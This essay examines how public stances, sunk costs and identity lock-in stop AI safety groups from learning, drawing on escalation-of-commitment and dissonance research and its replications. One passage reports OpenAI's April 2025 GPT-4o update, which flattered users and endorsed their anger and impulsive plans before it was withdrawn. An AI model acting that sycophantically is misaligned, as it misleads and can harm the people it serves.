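# How public stances and sunk commitments block learning in AI safety organizations

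## How can an organization act in order to learn and still not learn?

AI safety organizations try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will do serious harm, including human extinction. They include advocacy groups that press governments for regulation, philanthropic funders that pay for research and campaigning, and laboratories that build AI models, to the extent that they work on making those models safe. Few of these organizations can know in advance which of their efforts will help, because the technology changes quickly and there is little precedent. So many of them act partly to learn. They choose a course of action, watch the results, and intend to adjust.

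An organization can act, collect the results and still change nothing, because adjusting to results is harder than collecting them. Someone has to alter or abandon something the organization has paid for and perhaps defended in public, often because of a result that a reasonable colleague could interpret the opposite way.

### An advocacy group, a funder and a laboratory

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In late 2024 it began briefing UK parliamentarians and asking each to support a public statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. Each meeting is also a small experiment on the pitch. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, advises other campaigners to keep about 80% of a pitch fixed and use the remaining 20% to try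 new arguments and examples.

A funder can learn from its grants. Open Philanthropy (which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, as it explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review) invited staff who proposed a grant to write down dated predictions with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. Once the date had passed, somebody scored the prediction true or false, and staff could check whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. The forecasters did reasonably well, except that events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though that figure rests on eight predictions. Prieto also points out that the person who makes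 a prediction usually scores it too, and may unknowingly pick easy questions or interpret an ambiguous outcome in their own favor.

OpenAI calls its version of acting to learn "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves in steps, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real use of the current one. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the formal tests had generally looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and launched the update. Three days after completing the release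 it began to withdraw the update, and within the week it called the launch "the wrong call".

### How far a result should move a belief

Learning here means updating: changing a belief, and the decision that rests on it, in proportion to new evidence. The proportion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a result is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. To update, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

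new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the result may feel.

García Martínez notes that parliamentarians and their staff are polite and will not tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. A warm reception is therefore nearly as likely from a lawmaker who has privately dismissed the idea as from one who is convinced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of convinced lawmakers are warm and 90% of unconvinced ones are too. Warmth is then only about 1.06 times as likely from a convinced lawmaker, so it should raise a campaigner's estimate that the lawmaker is convinced from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that half of the convinced lawmakers would sign a public statement and only 5% of the unconvinced would. A signature is then 10 times as likely from a convinced lawmaker, and should raise the same estimate from 50% to 91%. García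 Martínez therefore looks for tangible signals, such as support for the campaign, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers who had heard the request had agreed to support the statement.

It is easy to forget that a likelihood ratio applies only to a particular pair of hypotheses. A lawmaker's signature is strong evidence about whether they are willing to take a public stance, but it may be rather weak evidence about whether the campaign will make AI safer.

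### What a trial is worth

The value of acting to learn can be calculated. Suppose a group is running a campaign that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Continuing is worth +10 if the campaign is sound, in whatever units the group uses to measure good done, and −6 if it is unsound, perhaps because a bad campaign uses up goodwill that a better one would need. Stopping is worth 0. If the group can't find out more, continuing has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 6) = 2, so it should continue.

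Suppose 100 groups like this each run a trial, such as a pilot in one region, that gives the right answer 80% of the time.

| | Sound campaigns | Unsound campaigns | Total value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 40 | 10 | (40 × 10) − (10 × 6) = +340 |
| Bad result | 10 | 40 | (10 × 10) − (40 × 6) = −140 |

If every group with a good result continues and every group with a bad result stops, the total is 340, or an average of 3.4 per group. Continuing blindly gave 2 per group, so the trial is worth 1.4 per group.

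All of that 1.4 comes from the bad results, because after a good result the group would continue, as it would have without the trial. Let *r* be the probability that the group would stop after a bad result. The trial is then worth 1.4*r*. A group that would stop half the time gets 0.7 from it, and a group that would never stop gets nothing, however well it designed the pilot and however honestly it wrote up the findings. If running the trial uses resources worth 0.5, a group whose *r* is below about 0.36 would do better to skip it.

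Before the result is in, almost any group would estimate its own *r* at or near 1, because it has announced that it is acting to learn. But what matters is the value of *r* afterwards, when the group has spent the money and those who argued for starting are the ones who would have to stop.

The trial's value also depends on its accuracy. If it gave the right answer only 60% of the time, a bad result would still leave a 40% chance that the campaign was sound, and continuing would be worth slightly more than stopping (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4). Even a perfectly open-minded group would continue after either result, so the trial would be worth nothing to it.

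### Correcting a tactic and questioning a goal

An organization can have a high *r* for some of its decisions and a very low one for others. Chris Argyris, who studied how organizations learn, distinguished two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, people change their methods to reach an objective they already have. In double-loop learning, they question the objective itself or the assumptions beneath it. *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, a short introduction to the idea, illustrates the difference with a household thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees is doing single-loop learning when it corrects the temperature. Double-loop learning starts when someone in the house asks whether 68 is the right setting.

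Argyris (1977), in *Double loop learning in organizations*, argued that people can do this only where they can challenge assumptions, norms and objectives and have an opposing idea to compare them with. He thought older and more successful organizations were especially prone to dilemmas because their members had buried the deep-seated issues early on.

ControlAI's single-loop learning looks excellent. ControlAI reports that its briefing improves every week as staff revise their materials and arguments after meetings, and the share of briefed lawmakers who go on to support the campaign has risen from about one in three to about one in two. It is harder to tell whether lawmakers' support leads to the prevention of superintelligence. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) calls the UK a "proof of concept" and writes that the group has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions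 directly on extinction risk works, but the report mostly counts supporters, debates, media pieces and messages to lawmakers. The campaign's statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is less than a prohibition.

Comparing ControlAI's campaign with others adds only a little evidence about whether it works. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) compares it with eight other UK campaigns and finds that it recruited supporters at or near the fastest rate, with 125 signatories in sixteen months. The two writers declare that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. They also grant that it remains to be seen whether the support will turn into enacted policy. The People's Pledge, one of the campaigns they compare, signed up only 87 MPs for a referendum on EU membership, yet they judge that it contributed to a constitutional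 change far bigger than anything ControlAI has achieved so far. Counting signatures can help an organization improve its briefings, but it would do little to reveal that briefings were the wrong instrument.

The funder's predictions have a similar limit. Prieto's examples are mostly about whether a grantee will hire staff, open offices or win commitments, and about half of all the predictions fall due within two years. One example gives an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant, which is partly a prediction about the forecaster's own later opinion. A forecaster could score very well on such questions without ever testing whether the whole line of funding does any good. That larger question matters more as the funding grows. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety,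 security and the growth of the field in 2024, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. This may well be the right choice if time is as short as the funder believes, but it leaves fewer points at which a colleague could supply Argyris's opposing idea.

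OpenAI responded quickly to the sycophancy episode. Besides restoring the old model, it committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It did not reconsider its principle of learning by release, and concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. One bad update, reversed within days, is probably too little evidence to overturn a whole approach, so keeping the principle was not a serious failing in itself. But if a smooth release is taken as evidence that iterative deployment works, and a rough one as evidence of how much there is to learn from deploying, then both results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and no release could count against the policy.

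OpenAI has revised its underlying assumptions at least once. It says it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steps and concludes that deployment aids safety. This change fits Argyris's description of double-loop learning, but the new conclusion also suits a company with products to release, and a reader can't tell from OpenAI's account whether learning or commercial interest explains the change.

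### Four obstacles, and a difficulty of proof

Four things can keep a group from adjusting. People who have spent money or effort on a plan can find it hard to stop, because stopping means admitting a loss that they can put off by continuing. Those who have taken a public position must contradict their own record to change it, whether they are a campaigner with a slogan or a laboratory with a published safety policy, like the one Anthropic issued in 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. Supporters, donors or allies may stop trusting a group that backs down, a loss known as an audience cost. And unclear results let people see what they already expected. OpenAI, for example, likened the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, which observers took as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on how they had thought AI would progress.

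Spending, position and audience all lower *r*. Unclear results make the trial less accurate, and they also give a group that was never going to stop a respectable reason to continue.

Outsiders will find it very hard to show that an organization has failed to learn. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, for example, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and over 100 parliamentarians have since signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) concludes from this experience that a group should change course on limited evidence when the issue is peripheral and persisting could do harm, but should demand much more evidence before reconsidering a core principle or a message it cares about deeply.

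Persisting was probably right, because a few people's guesses about how their colleagues would behave are weak evidence, and asking the colleagues took little effort. The rule is more worrying, because it would protect a mistaken core message for as long as a correct one. People do often care about an idea because they have good grounds for it, and García Martínez has some, since the disputed word comes from a warning that leading AI scientists signed. But in the worked example, a group has good reason to continue after a bad result if it had strong evidence beforehand, or if continuing would do little harm should the campaign prove unsound. How much its members care about the campaign doesn't affect the calculation.

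An outsider who sees a group carry on after a bad result can't tell whether it was right to do so. Suppose a group was 80% confident in its campaign before the trial. The bad result lowers its confidence to 50%, where continuing is still worth +2, so it should continue. A group that started at 50% falls to 20%, where continuing is worth −2.8, so it should stop. If the second group carries on anyway, the two look the same from outside, and unless they wrote down their starting confidence, either can claim afterwards that it started at 80%.

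Eventual success doesn't settle the matter either. If all 50 groups with bad results in the table above had pressed on, ten would have turned out to have sound campaigns, and could truthfully report that they had been right to ignore the discouragement. The other forty would have had less reason to write anything. A somewhat better sign is whether a group treats welcome and unwelcome news alike. García Martínez recommends asking whether any given feedback came from two people, five or twenty. A group that asks this about praise as often as about criticism at least applies one standard, though an outsider would usually need its internal records to check.

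## Why do people put more into a course that is failing?

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Someone who watches a single organization carry on after a bad result has nothing to compare it with, so since the 1970s researchers have also studied escalation through experiments. They give two groups of people the same facts about a failing project and vary only their history with it. If the people with a history put in more money than the newcomers, the facts alone can't explain the difference.

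### The student executives

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Each of 240 business school students played the financial officer of a company whose income was falling. The directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw both divisions' income over the next five years. For some, the division that received the money had gone on losing while the other had become profitable, and for the rest the reverse was true. Each student then divided $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

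After a failure, students who had made the first choice gave the failing division significantly more than students who had inherited it. After a success, it made no difference who had chosen. Students whose choice had failed also put more into their division than students whose choice had succeeded, though one would expect the opposite from people learning from results.

Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people defend an earlier choice so that they can keep seeing themselves, or being seen, as competent. Cutting off the division would concede that the first $10 million was a mistake, while funding it keeps open the possibility that the choice has just not paid off yet. A later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), added that after a setback people can often recoup their losses by committing more, so each loss can become a reason for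 the next investment.

Other people's opinions can add to the pressure to persist. Fox and Staw (1979) had participants play administrators, and those given insecure jobs and sceptical boards committed more to a failing policy. An administrator in that position may expect to lose the job if they admit an error.

### Money that is already gone

Self-justification applies only to people who made the original choice. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) looked for an effect that depends only on a sunk cost, which is money, time or reputation already spent that no later choice can recover. They sold season tickets at a university theatre and randomly charged buyers either the full price of $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in each of the discount groups. The difference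 disappeared in the second half of the season.

The customers in the theatre study were spending their own money, which is a strength, but the evidence is rather thin. The final sample was 54 people, the difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, and a $2 discount had as much effect as a $7 one.

Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Some students read that their project was 90% complete and decided whether to spend the last 10% of the budget. Others read that an employee had just proposed the project and decided whether to spend $1 million on it. Arkes and Blumer also ran both versions in the third person, about a company called Acme.

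| | Project 90% complete | Project not yet started |
|---|---|---|
| "You" are the president | 41 of 48 would spend (85%) | 10 of 60 would spend (17%) |
| Acme's decision | 37 of 58 would spend (64%) | 2 of 37 would spend (5%) |

Self-justification does not easily explain the Acme results, because the students had no earlier choice at Acme to defend and most still wanted to finish the plane. Playing the president raised the figure from 64% to 85%, so personal involvement may add to the effect. But Arkes and Blumer found no detectable difference when they varied involvement in a scenario about choosing between two ski trips, and they drew no firm conclusion.

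People may put more into a failing course mainly because they don't want to look wasteful. In 1981, for example, a US senator defended an unfinished waterway by arguing that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. A dislike of waste can also make people refuse a good investment. When students imagined a bankrupt competitor offering them an excellent printing press for $10,000, 77% would buy it if they had recently spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% would if they had spent that money on another press. An organization that has just paid for one programme might turn down a better one for the same reason.

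Knowing about the error doesn't seem to help much. The original ski question asked students to choose between a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more, with both tickets already paid for. Arkes and Blumer gave it to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs in class that semester, and 20 chose the expensive trip. Among 61 psychology students who had never taken economics, 22 did.

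### Losses, finishing lines and preferences

Researchers have proposed many other explanations, some of which can apply together. For example, a director can be embarrassed by a loss and also keen to win the money back. In over 35 years there had been little systematic effort to compare the explanations, so Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) set out to do so in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, using a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

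Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, drew on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. In an invented example, suppose a gain or loss of *x* has a felt size of √*x*. A director can spend 9 on a last push that has a one-in-four chance of producing something worth 25 and otherwise produces nothing. The average return is 6.25, less than the 9 spent, so this is a bad investment for anyone.

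A newcomer who has spent nothing sees a one-in-four chance of gaining 16 and a three-in-four chance of losing 9:

(0.25 × √16) − (0.75 × √9) = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25

Doing nothing feels like 0, so the newcomer declines. A director who has already spent 16 sees things differently. Stopping means a certain loss of 16, which feels like −√16 = −4. Going on means a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a three-in-four chance of being down 25:

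0.75 × −√25 = −3.75

This is slightly less painful than stopping, so the director spends the 9. Prospect theory also holds that people give extra weight to losses that are certain, which would make stopping look even worse.

Loss framing can explain the Acme results, since a reader can adopt the company's reference point without having made its decisions. But it can't explain Staw's result by itself, because the company had lost the same amount no matter who had chosen the division.

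Nearness to completion may explain part of what looks like a sunk cost effect. In the radar question, the students who were told they had spent the money were also told the plane was 90% finished. Conlon and Garland varied spending and completion separately in five experiments. Completion had a substantial effect on people's willingness to continue, and the amount already spent had almost none. Conlon and Garland suggested that as a project advances, finishing it takes precedence over other goals, including economic ones.

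People may also put more into a failing project they chose because they like it more. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who made the first choice usually prefer the option they chose, while those who inherited the choice include some who would have chosen differently. Suppose everyone gives $12 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other. People who made the choice would give the chosen division $12 million. If half of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other division, they would give the chosen one $10 million on average. An experimenter would find a responsibility effect of $2 million even though nobody was trying to justify an earlier decision.

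In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that responsibility had no effect beyond this difference in preferences. People who hadn't made the choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Perhaps Staw saw no gap after a success because the good results had persuaded people who would originally have chosen differently.

An organization can counter self-justification by giving the next decision to somebody with no stake in the last one. But if the problem is preference, a replacement who shares the old director's opinions will persist just as long. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested separating the two decisions in a working organization and found only conditional support for it as a way to reduce escalation.

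Agency theory, which deals with managers whose interests differ from those of the people they work for, can explain escalation without any error of judgement. In the units of the earlier worked example, continuing a campaign with a 20% chance of being sound is worth −2.8, so its backers would want it to stop. But if the director will lose her job when the campaign closes, continuing is sensible for her because it gives her a 20% chance of keeping the job. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to information systems projects, accordingly models irrational and rational escalation separately. Fox and Staw's insecure administrators could fit either model.

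### How well the findings have held up

Staw's experiment has a poor record of replication. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated his materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, about one and a half times his sample. Participants gave more to projects that had done well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of reflection predicted escalation.

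Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues left that step out, which may matter. They argued that his hypothesis did not depend on it and that writing a justification could affect memory. But if people escalate because they need to justify themselves, having just written a justification might well make them escalate more. Białek and colleagues also ran no attention checks, but removed people who finished the survey very quickly or very slowly.

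Other replications have been somewhat more successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a mixed result from 2022 alongside the Polish failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw's finding. Białek and colleagues also list conflicting older studies, which found escalation in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. The evidence for remedies may be no stronger, since FORRT also records a failed replication of a well-known test by Simonson and Staw.

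The evidence for the sunk cost effect is stronger, at least when people answer questions about imaginary situations. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, although some of it may come from how close the projects were to completion. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants in total, using samples several times larger than those of the early studies. The effect also appeared when somebody else had made the investment. For instance, participants were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if another person had put time, effort and money into it.

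Results from behaviour are less consistent. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they made actual choices in a task. But bidders do seem to show the sunk cost effect in penny auctions, where everyone pays their last bid and only the highest bidder gets the product.

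The evidence for this bias comes from executives as well as students. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* studied senior executives and found a strong bias towards continuing with new products that had failed. Giving them better information did little to reduce it. I think there is at most an even chance that Staw is right that people persist because they made the original choice themselves. I am considerably more confident that people who have started something are slow to stop.

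### When carrying on is the right decision

Escalation is an error only if stopping would have been better, and many of the experiments can't show that it would have been. Heath (1995) objected that Staw's studies didn't specify the costs and benefits of further investment. A student who gave most of the $20 million to a struggling division might have reasoned that it needed the money more, and the study materials contained no information that would disprove this.

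The radar question has a similar weakness. When Arkes and Blumer asked another set of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those told they had already spent most of the budget gave an average of 41%, and those told they hadn't started gave 34%. At 41%, spending the last $1 million is worthwhile if a successful plane would earn more than about $2.4 million. At 34%, it would have to earn more than about $2.9 million. Either amount seems plausible for an aircraft, so finishing it could be reasonable. But a gap of seven percentage points is far too small to explain why 85% of one group would spend the money and only 17% of the other.

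Finishing a bad project is often sensible because most of the cost comes early. A project that costs 10 in total and will be worth 6 when complete is not worth starting. But once 9 has been spent, spending the last 1 brings in 6, so a manager who stops to avoid wasting more money gives up a gain of 5.

Carrying on can also give a group useful information. Take a group that is 30% confident in its campaign after a bad result. In the units used earlier, committing to the campaign is worth (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 6) = −1.2, so by that measure the group should stop. Suppose, though, that one more small round would use up 0.5 units and show for certain whether the campaign was sound. Running that round and continuing only if the result is good is worth (0.3 × 10) − 0.5 = 2.5. Economists call this option value. A trial has this value only if a bad result would make the group stop. After using this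 argument two or three times, a group should probably trust it less with each further use.

An early failure is also a poor reason to stop a campaign if sound campaigns have a bad first year nearly as often as unsound ones. The early experiments offered little evidence that escalation persists over repeated investments. This is roughly what we would expect if some participants gave a project a second chance, then stopped investing when it failed again.

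### Quitting too soon

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) identifies two costly errors in a series of investments, which are sticking with a failing course too long and abandoning a successful one too soon. Escalation researchers mostly look for the first, but Heath argued that sunk costs can also produce the second. Someone who has budgeted a fixed sum for a project may stop when it runs out, even if a small further payment would bring a large return. That person is influenced by past spending just as much as someone who goes to a play because the ticket was expensive.

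Managers' past mistakes also seem to affect how much they put into a failing project. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one had different effects on how far people escalated their commitment the next time. An organization that warns its staff only about persisting could therefore replace that error with another, such as dropping promising projects, without reducing errors overall.

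### What an AI safety non-profit might have in common with these cases

None of these experiments studied an AI safety organization, so extending them to one is inference. The preference account probably applies best. People tend to join a campaign to prevent superintelligence because they already think the campaign is a good idea, so a colleague who had no part in launching it may be just as reluctant to end it as the founder.

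Agency problems also seem likely. A company with a failing product eventually loses customers, but the people a safety non-profit hopes to protect don't buy anything from it. Its donors can stop giving, but they often rely on reports from staff whose jobs depend on the programme. Olivola's results suggest that staff might also persist out of respect for what donors have already given.

Loss framing may apply less to AI safety organizations than one would expect. Staw's students had five years of income figures and could see that they had lost money. A group with a goal as broad as reducing extinction risk, and a payoff that is decades away or invisible, may never have to call its programme a loss. Its staff could therefore carry on without feeling any of the discomfort that prospect theory describes.

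It is hard to judge how close a goal like safe AI is to completion, since nobody knows what 90% of the way there would look like. But smaller targets have clear endpoints. When a campaign is five signatures short of a hundred, the obvious next step is to collect five more, and staff could easily keep working toward targets like this without asking whether those signatures are worth more than some other use of their time.

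Short grants could have the opposite effect. If a programme needs five years to show results but has funding for only one, the money may run out long before there is good evidence that the programme has failed.

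## What does a public position do to the people who take it?

Most people in the escalation experiments only had to decide how to spend some money. An AI safety group also publicly states its beliefs, then hires staff and raises funds based on them.

### How an opinion becomes a membership

Identity lock-in is the state in which a position has become part of who a person or group is, so that dropping it feels like a loss of self or membership. It can develop without anyone intending it. For example, a new non-profit might publish a call for a ban on superintelligence. At first the ban is just the founders' opinion, and they could withdraw it with some embarrassment. Then the group advertises jobs, which attract people who want a ban, and donors who want one send money. Two years later, an employee begins to doubt that a ban would work. If she follows her doubt, she may have to give up her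 friendships with colleagues, a salary funded by people who want a ban, and her reputation as someone who campaigns for one.

Small biases at each stage can produce near-unanimity without anyone changing their mind. Suppose suitable candidates are evenly divided on the ban, but those in favour are four times as likely to apply, twice as likely to be hired if they apply, and twice as likely to stay for three years once hired. The odds that a long-serving employee favours the ban are then 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, which means about 94% of long-serving staff favour it.

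A group that hires people because they support a ban would be full of people who favour one whether or not it was a good idea, so an employee who asks colleagues for a second opinion will learn very little from their agreement. It can still make sense to hire by stance, since a campaign whose staff doubted its aim would probably go badly, but the group will need to get criticism from people outside its staff.

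### Writing down the length of a line

Commitment can change how people respond to others even when the question is trivial. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on 24 of the 36 trials the other three participants all gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, those three were accomplices of the experimenters. In the anonymous version, the students were separated by partitions and saw lights on a panel, which they took to be the others' answers.

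Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others thought. They used a toy pad that they wiped clean after each trial, an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, or a signed sheet that they knew they would hand in. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students erred in the majority's direction.

| What students wrote beforehand | Anonymous | Face to face |
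|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Answer on a signed sheet | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Among the anonymous students, an erasable note reduced these errors by about a third and a lasting one by about three quarters. Surprisingly, an unsigned sheet that nobody was going to collect worked as well as a signed one. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that writing something permanent made students feel that others could see it. Each average comes from only 11 to 13 students, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

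The students had judged correctly and the majority was wrong, so commitment protected a correct judgement. This is evidence that commitment isn't always bad for learning. But it protected their judgement by making them less responsive to what other people said. Deutsch and Gerard didn't test a majority that was right, and a student who had written down a mistake might have defended it just as firmly.

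Judging the length of a line is also much easier than answering most questions in AI safety. When the experimenters took the lines away before anyone answered, students who had written nothing followed the majority more often than when the lines stayed in view. Writing an answer down reduced or removed that difference. People working on an uncertain question may therefore benefit more from recording their own view before a meeting, but they may also be hurt more if they then treat that view as settled.

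### Arguing for something one does not believe

The students with the lines were defending what they already thought. The psychologist Leon Festinger made a stronger claim in his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, that acting against a belief can change it. Someone who notices two inconsistent thoughts feels uncomfortable and tries to reconcile them. For example, a campaigner might know that she told Parliament a ban would work, and also doubt that it would. She can't take back what she said, so it is easier to stop doubting.

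Psychologists have mostly tested this with induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest such test, with 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The laboratories recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Two groups wrote against their own opinion, which in most laboratories meant students arguing for higher tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to write. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about an unrelated policy.

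The two groups who argued for the unpopular policy ended up equally favourable to it (d = −0.03, where d is the difference in standard deviations), even though the reminder did make students feel freer. The theory predicts instead that the students who were free to refuse will change their attitude most, because the others can tell themselves that they had no choice. Arguing for the policy did have a small effect. Students who had been free to refuse were about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than those who wrote on the unrelated topic (d = 0.26).

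Vaidis and colleagues suggest that dissonance may not depend on choice. The students may also have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of reasons. Those who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those who had a choice, the most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drove the change. This may be because students with strong opinions were both more uncomfortable and harder to persuade.

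Critics of the replication pointed out that students in the "no choice" group still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that some earlier studies had reported the effect even though their "no choice" groups felt freer than this one. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. But their replication averaged 1,274 people per group, while the original experiment had ten and most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than thirty. The classic finding about choice now looks doubtful, though making the argument does seem to have a small effect.

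An organization should probably still worry about the effect of arguing for a position, because it can occur even when people don't choose to do so. A press officer assigned to write an article in favour of a ban may come to like the ban slightly more. The experiment measured attitudes straight after the essay, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up in someone who makes the same case every week for years.

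### The flood that did not come

The most famous evidence for dissonance comes from a group with far more at stake than tuition fees. *When Prophecy Fails*, which Festinger published with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter in 1956, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed that extraterrestrials had told her a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue the believers before it. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

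No saucer came. That night one member, Charles Laughead, a physician who had lost his university job for promoting the prophecy, said that he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he said, which describes identity lock-in well. Early that morning Martin wrote down a new message saying the group had spread so much light that the flood would not happen. Members who had turned reporters away now contacted the press themselves. The book concluded that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers around them, respond to disproof by trying harder to recruit.

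*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares this account with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concludes that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Its members had written for magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to join. Laughead's speech was also prompted by Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry". Riecken had mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He told Laughead that he was struggling with his own faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave the speech in response. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the new message.

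According to Kelly, Martin soon recanted and the group dissolved. She never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites studies of other failed prophecies among Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses. These studies generally didn't find the surge in recruiting that the book describes.

Kelly's evidence that the researchers interfered is strong, because it comes from their own notes. His claim that Martin recanted is weaker. She told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, but she might have said that to protect her self-image. Kelly found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife. He also accepts that members kept their belief for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. The blog SocraticGadfly (2025) quotes a news report that not everyone thinks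 Kelly's arguments completely upend the original research. Even so, the observers prompted the key events, so the case is weak evidence of how believers behave when left alone.

In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one commenter remarked that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team fits the theory better than the cult does, because the team kept promoting the theory after its own prediction failed. Another objected that a few authors who fabricate evidence to advance their careers are very different from a large group that keeps believing a falsified prophecy.

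Kelly also points out that retrospective studies tend to find groups that survived a failed prophecy, because those that collapsed are harder to observe. Impressions of advocacy groups could have the same bias, since critics are more likely to notice and write about an organization that clings to a failed position than one that quietly dropped its position or closed.

### Changed minds, hidden doubts and like-minded recruits

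Suppose everyone at a campaign group sounds more certain than the staff did three years earlier. They may have come to believe their own statements more, as the essay writers did, or they may be hiding their doubts. Or the group may have recruited people who already agreed, while those who disagreed left. Only in the first case have people changed their minds, and a remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

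A group could begin to find out why its employees agree with its public position by recording their views when they join and surveying them anonymously each year. Suppose all 20 employees publicly support a proposed ban. If only 14 support it in the anonymous survey, the other six are probably hiding doubts. If all 20 support it in the survey and did when they joined, recruitment explains the agreement. If all 20 support it in the survey but five were undecided when they joined, those five have changed their minds, though the survey can't show whether they were persuaded by good evidence or by repeating the group's case so often.

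People may not voice every doubt even when they are anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard told one set of anonymous students that they formed a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students followed the wrong majority an average of 12.47 times out of 24, about twice as often as anonymous students who were not in a group, even though each error hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Colleagues who think they are helping to prevent human extinction presumably feel a much stronger obligation to each other.

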